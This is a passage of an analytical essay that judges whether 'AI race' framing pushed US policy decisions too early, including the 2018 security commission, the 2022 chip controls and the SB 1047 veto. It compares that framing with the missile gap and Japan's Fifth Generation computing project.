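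Racial imagery may explain part of the tone of the warnings and why some people believed them so easily. But Americans exaggerated Soviet strength too, so this kind of alarm can arise without it. Suspicion can also do damage even when the underlying concern is real. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, drew accusations of racial profiling. Some Chinese-American scientists considered leaving the country, at a time when American AI research depended heavily on people from China.

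### What the critics have at stake

The critics have interests of their own. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, and many people in that field want safety rules that companies often oppose with the race argument. But it also funded CSET and RAND, which Liu counts among the promoters of the race, so its funding doesn't reliably predict which side a recipient will take.

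The same is true of defence industry money. Defence contractors donate to the think tank CNAS, yet it published an argument that the phrase "arms race" doesn't fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon (CNAS 2021).

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by critics from diplomacy, economics and national security. Verity Harding, who led the project, was once DeepMind's global head of policy (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). One contributor is president of the MacArthur Foundation. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funded McInerney's article. The Chinese government, which owns Beijing Review, would gain directly if Washington dropped the chip controls, and so would Nvidia. These ties are reasons to check the critics' evidence, just as Schmidt's investments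 are a reason to check his.

### The case for acting early

Some measures, such as building chip factories and embargoing chips, do little good if a government waits for proof that its rival has caught up. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, accept that countries have kept leads in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft for decades. The important knowledge in those fields lies in factories and their engineers' experience, so a rival can't get it just by reading. This is a good argument for controlling chip-making equipment early.

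Some countries have also acted too late. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, cited by He and Heeks, warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy had done when aircraft carriers appeared. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that race talk would weaken safety precautions, but also held that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself".

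Acting early can be worthwhile even if China will probably not catch up. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China will catch up, causing the United States a loss of 100, and that a measure costing 10 would reduce this loss to 40. The expected cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20 without the measure and 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 with it.

But if the measure also provokes China into trying harder, raising the chance to 35 percent, its expected cost becomes 10 + 0.35 × 40 = 24, and the United States would have done better to do nothing. A government can therefore be right to act on a forecast, but it has to consider the measure's cost and how the rival will respond. A study commission costs little and is unlikely to provoke anyone. Chip controls cost much more, and Beijing did respond to them.

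Officials may also have had intelligence that the public lacked. This is possible for military AI, where the public evidence was thin, but it is a weak defence of claims about AGI, because intelligence officials reportedly found no sign of the Chinese project that Sam Altman had described to them. In later interviews, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra attributed the 2022 controls largely to progress in language models, which anyone could follow.

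The defenders' other main argument is that Washington was turning against China anyway. He and Heeks trace the change to the Obama administration's "Pivot to Asia" in 2011. The 2017 National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor", and American tariffs on Chinese goods began in July 2018. A month later, the defence act that created the AI commission also barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment, tightened reviews of foreign investment and strengthened the government's powers over exports. Worries about Chinese money in American AI start-ups contributed to the investment rules, but Congress had reasons unrelated to AI to act against Huawei.

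### One test for three decisions

The race framing shaped a decision too early only if policymakers acted on it, the capability indicators did not yet support it, and the decision would have been different without it.

| | Security commission, August 2018 | Chip controls, October 2022 | SB 1047 veto, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons on record | Keeping a "technological advantage" in AI for national security | Weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses; officials later added language models | The bill covered only the largest models and could give a false sense of security |
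| What the indicators showed | China ahead in papers and close in highly cited ones; far behind in chips; half the American score on Ding's index | China level or ahead in highly cited papers; dependent on foreign chips; about two years behind in language models | China's best models several months behind |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Probably, perhaps with less emphasis on national security | Narrower controls probably; a ban covering all of China probably not | Probably |
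| Did the framing shape it too early? | Slightly | Yes, in how far the controls went | Probably not |

The section of the defence act that created the commission does not name China. It lists American competitiveness, ethics and the laws of war among the subjects to study. China's rise in cited papers was already a good reason to investigate, and a commission is partly a way of gathering evidence, so it is hard to argue that Congress set one up too soon.

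Other governments ordered similar studies without seeing themselves as China's main rival. In France, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a national AI report in March 2018, and a committee of Britain's House of Lords published another in April. The Pentagon set up an AI centre in June. Race framing probably explains some of the American commission's focus on security. The commission may have had most of its influence through people such as Jason Matheny and Chris McGuire, who later worked on technology policy for Biden.

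The US government was restricting China's computing power before Robert Work's speech on Chinese AI. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed China was using such machines for nuclear weapons research. The restrictions on Huawei and SMIC came later. A government worried about nuclear weapons and Huawei could have kept restricting one company or laboratory at a time.

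To justify a rule covering all of China, officials also had to believe that computing power in ordinary commercial data centres would help decide which country led in AI. GPT-3 and the scaling laws were good evidence that computing power mattered, but there was no comparable evidence that China was close to AGI or had a state programme to build it. Officials could have justified some controls on the importance of computing power alone, but Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" makes much more sense if the United States is in a race. The framing therefore influenced the controls before there was evidence of a close race. The controls could work only if China depended on foreign chips, and officials did have solid evidence of that.

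The China argument was less premature by the time of the SB 1047 veto. The best Chinese models were by then months rather than years behind, although He and Heeks cite a count in which the United States had produced 61 notable AI models and China only 15. There were also strong local reasons for the veto. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill.

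Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another safety law for the largest developers. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, so if fear of China had decided the veto, he should have been more reluctant in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, a much lighter burden than SB 1047 would have imposed. Lobbyists could also have influenced Newsom with the China argument without his mentioning it in the veto message.

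These are only three decisions, and we can't know how they would have gone without the race framing. But policies justified more openly by the race, such as Trump's AI Action Plan, came after DeepSeek's R1, when there was much better evidence that China was a close competitor.

### The missile gap

One of the publications that He and Heeks reviewed compares the fear of Chinese AI with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. A year later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles about a year after deploying the first ones, and 500 within about three years.

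Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, thought these estimates were too low. One of his sources was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice president of Convair, the company that built America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy then campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential race. By September 1961 the agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites and estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, while the United States had several dozen missiles on land and more on submarines.

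The United States continued its build-up after the correction and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own forces and passed the United States in land-based missiles around 1970, roughly a decade after the supposed gap. China also largely caught up in AI models, and in both cases it is hard to say how much the American response contributed to the rival's catching up. The Intercept (2019) complained that people who call for a new Sputnik moment remember the space programme but forget the nuclear arsenal that came with it.

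The missile gap episode also shows that secret intelligence doesn't always support the alarm. Photographs from U-2 spy planes made President Eisenhower doubt the gap, but he didn't want to reveal them, so the public heard mostly from people who knew less.

But the missile gap was a claim about how many missiles each side had, which satellite photographs could settle, and no photograph can show who leads in AI. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also misled Americans by boasting of missiles he didn't have, whereas the Chinese government listed its own weaknesses in its 2017 AI plan. And many of the AI warnings were forecasts, some of which came true, while the Soviet lead that Americans feared for the early 1960s never appeared.

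### Japan's Fifth Generation project

An earlier alarm was about AI itself. In April 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. Its engineers planned to express knowledge as logical rules and build machines with many processors to draw conclusions from them quickly. The next year the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found companies that sold AI software, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that Japan might dominate the computer industry.

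In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving army vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA had military reasons for the programme, but the Japanese project helped persuade Congress to pay for it. American companies also formed a joint research group, and competition with Japan helped lead Congress to relax antitrust rules for such groups in 1984. Technology companies later hoped competition with China would also bring public money and looser rules.

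Japan spent roughly $400 million on its project, less than half what DARPA spent. By 1992 its engineers had built working machines, but industry had little use for them, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. DARPA didn't get the intelligent machines it had hoped for either, although it funded useful work on parallel computers and machine vision.

Japan's Fifth Generation project failed largely because it relied on a method that didn't lead to the machines its planners wanted. Chinese developers use the same methods as American ones, and their models are only months behind. Japan was also an ally that depended on American military protection, so Washington had little reason to fear Japanese AI in a war. Americans did have reason to worry about Japanese technology in general, since Japan passed the United States in semiconductor sales in 1986, while the project was still under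 way.
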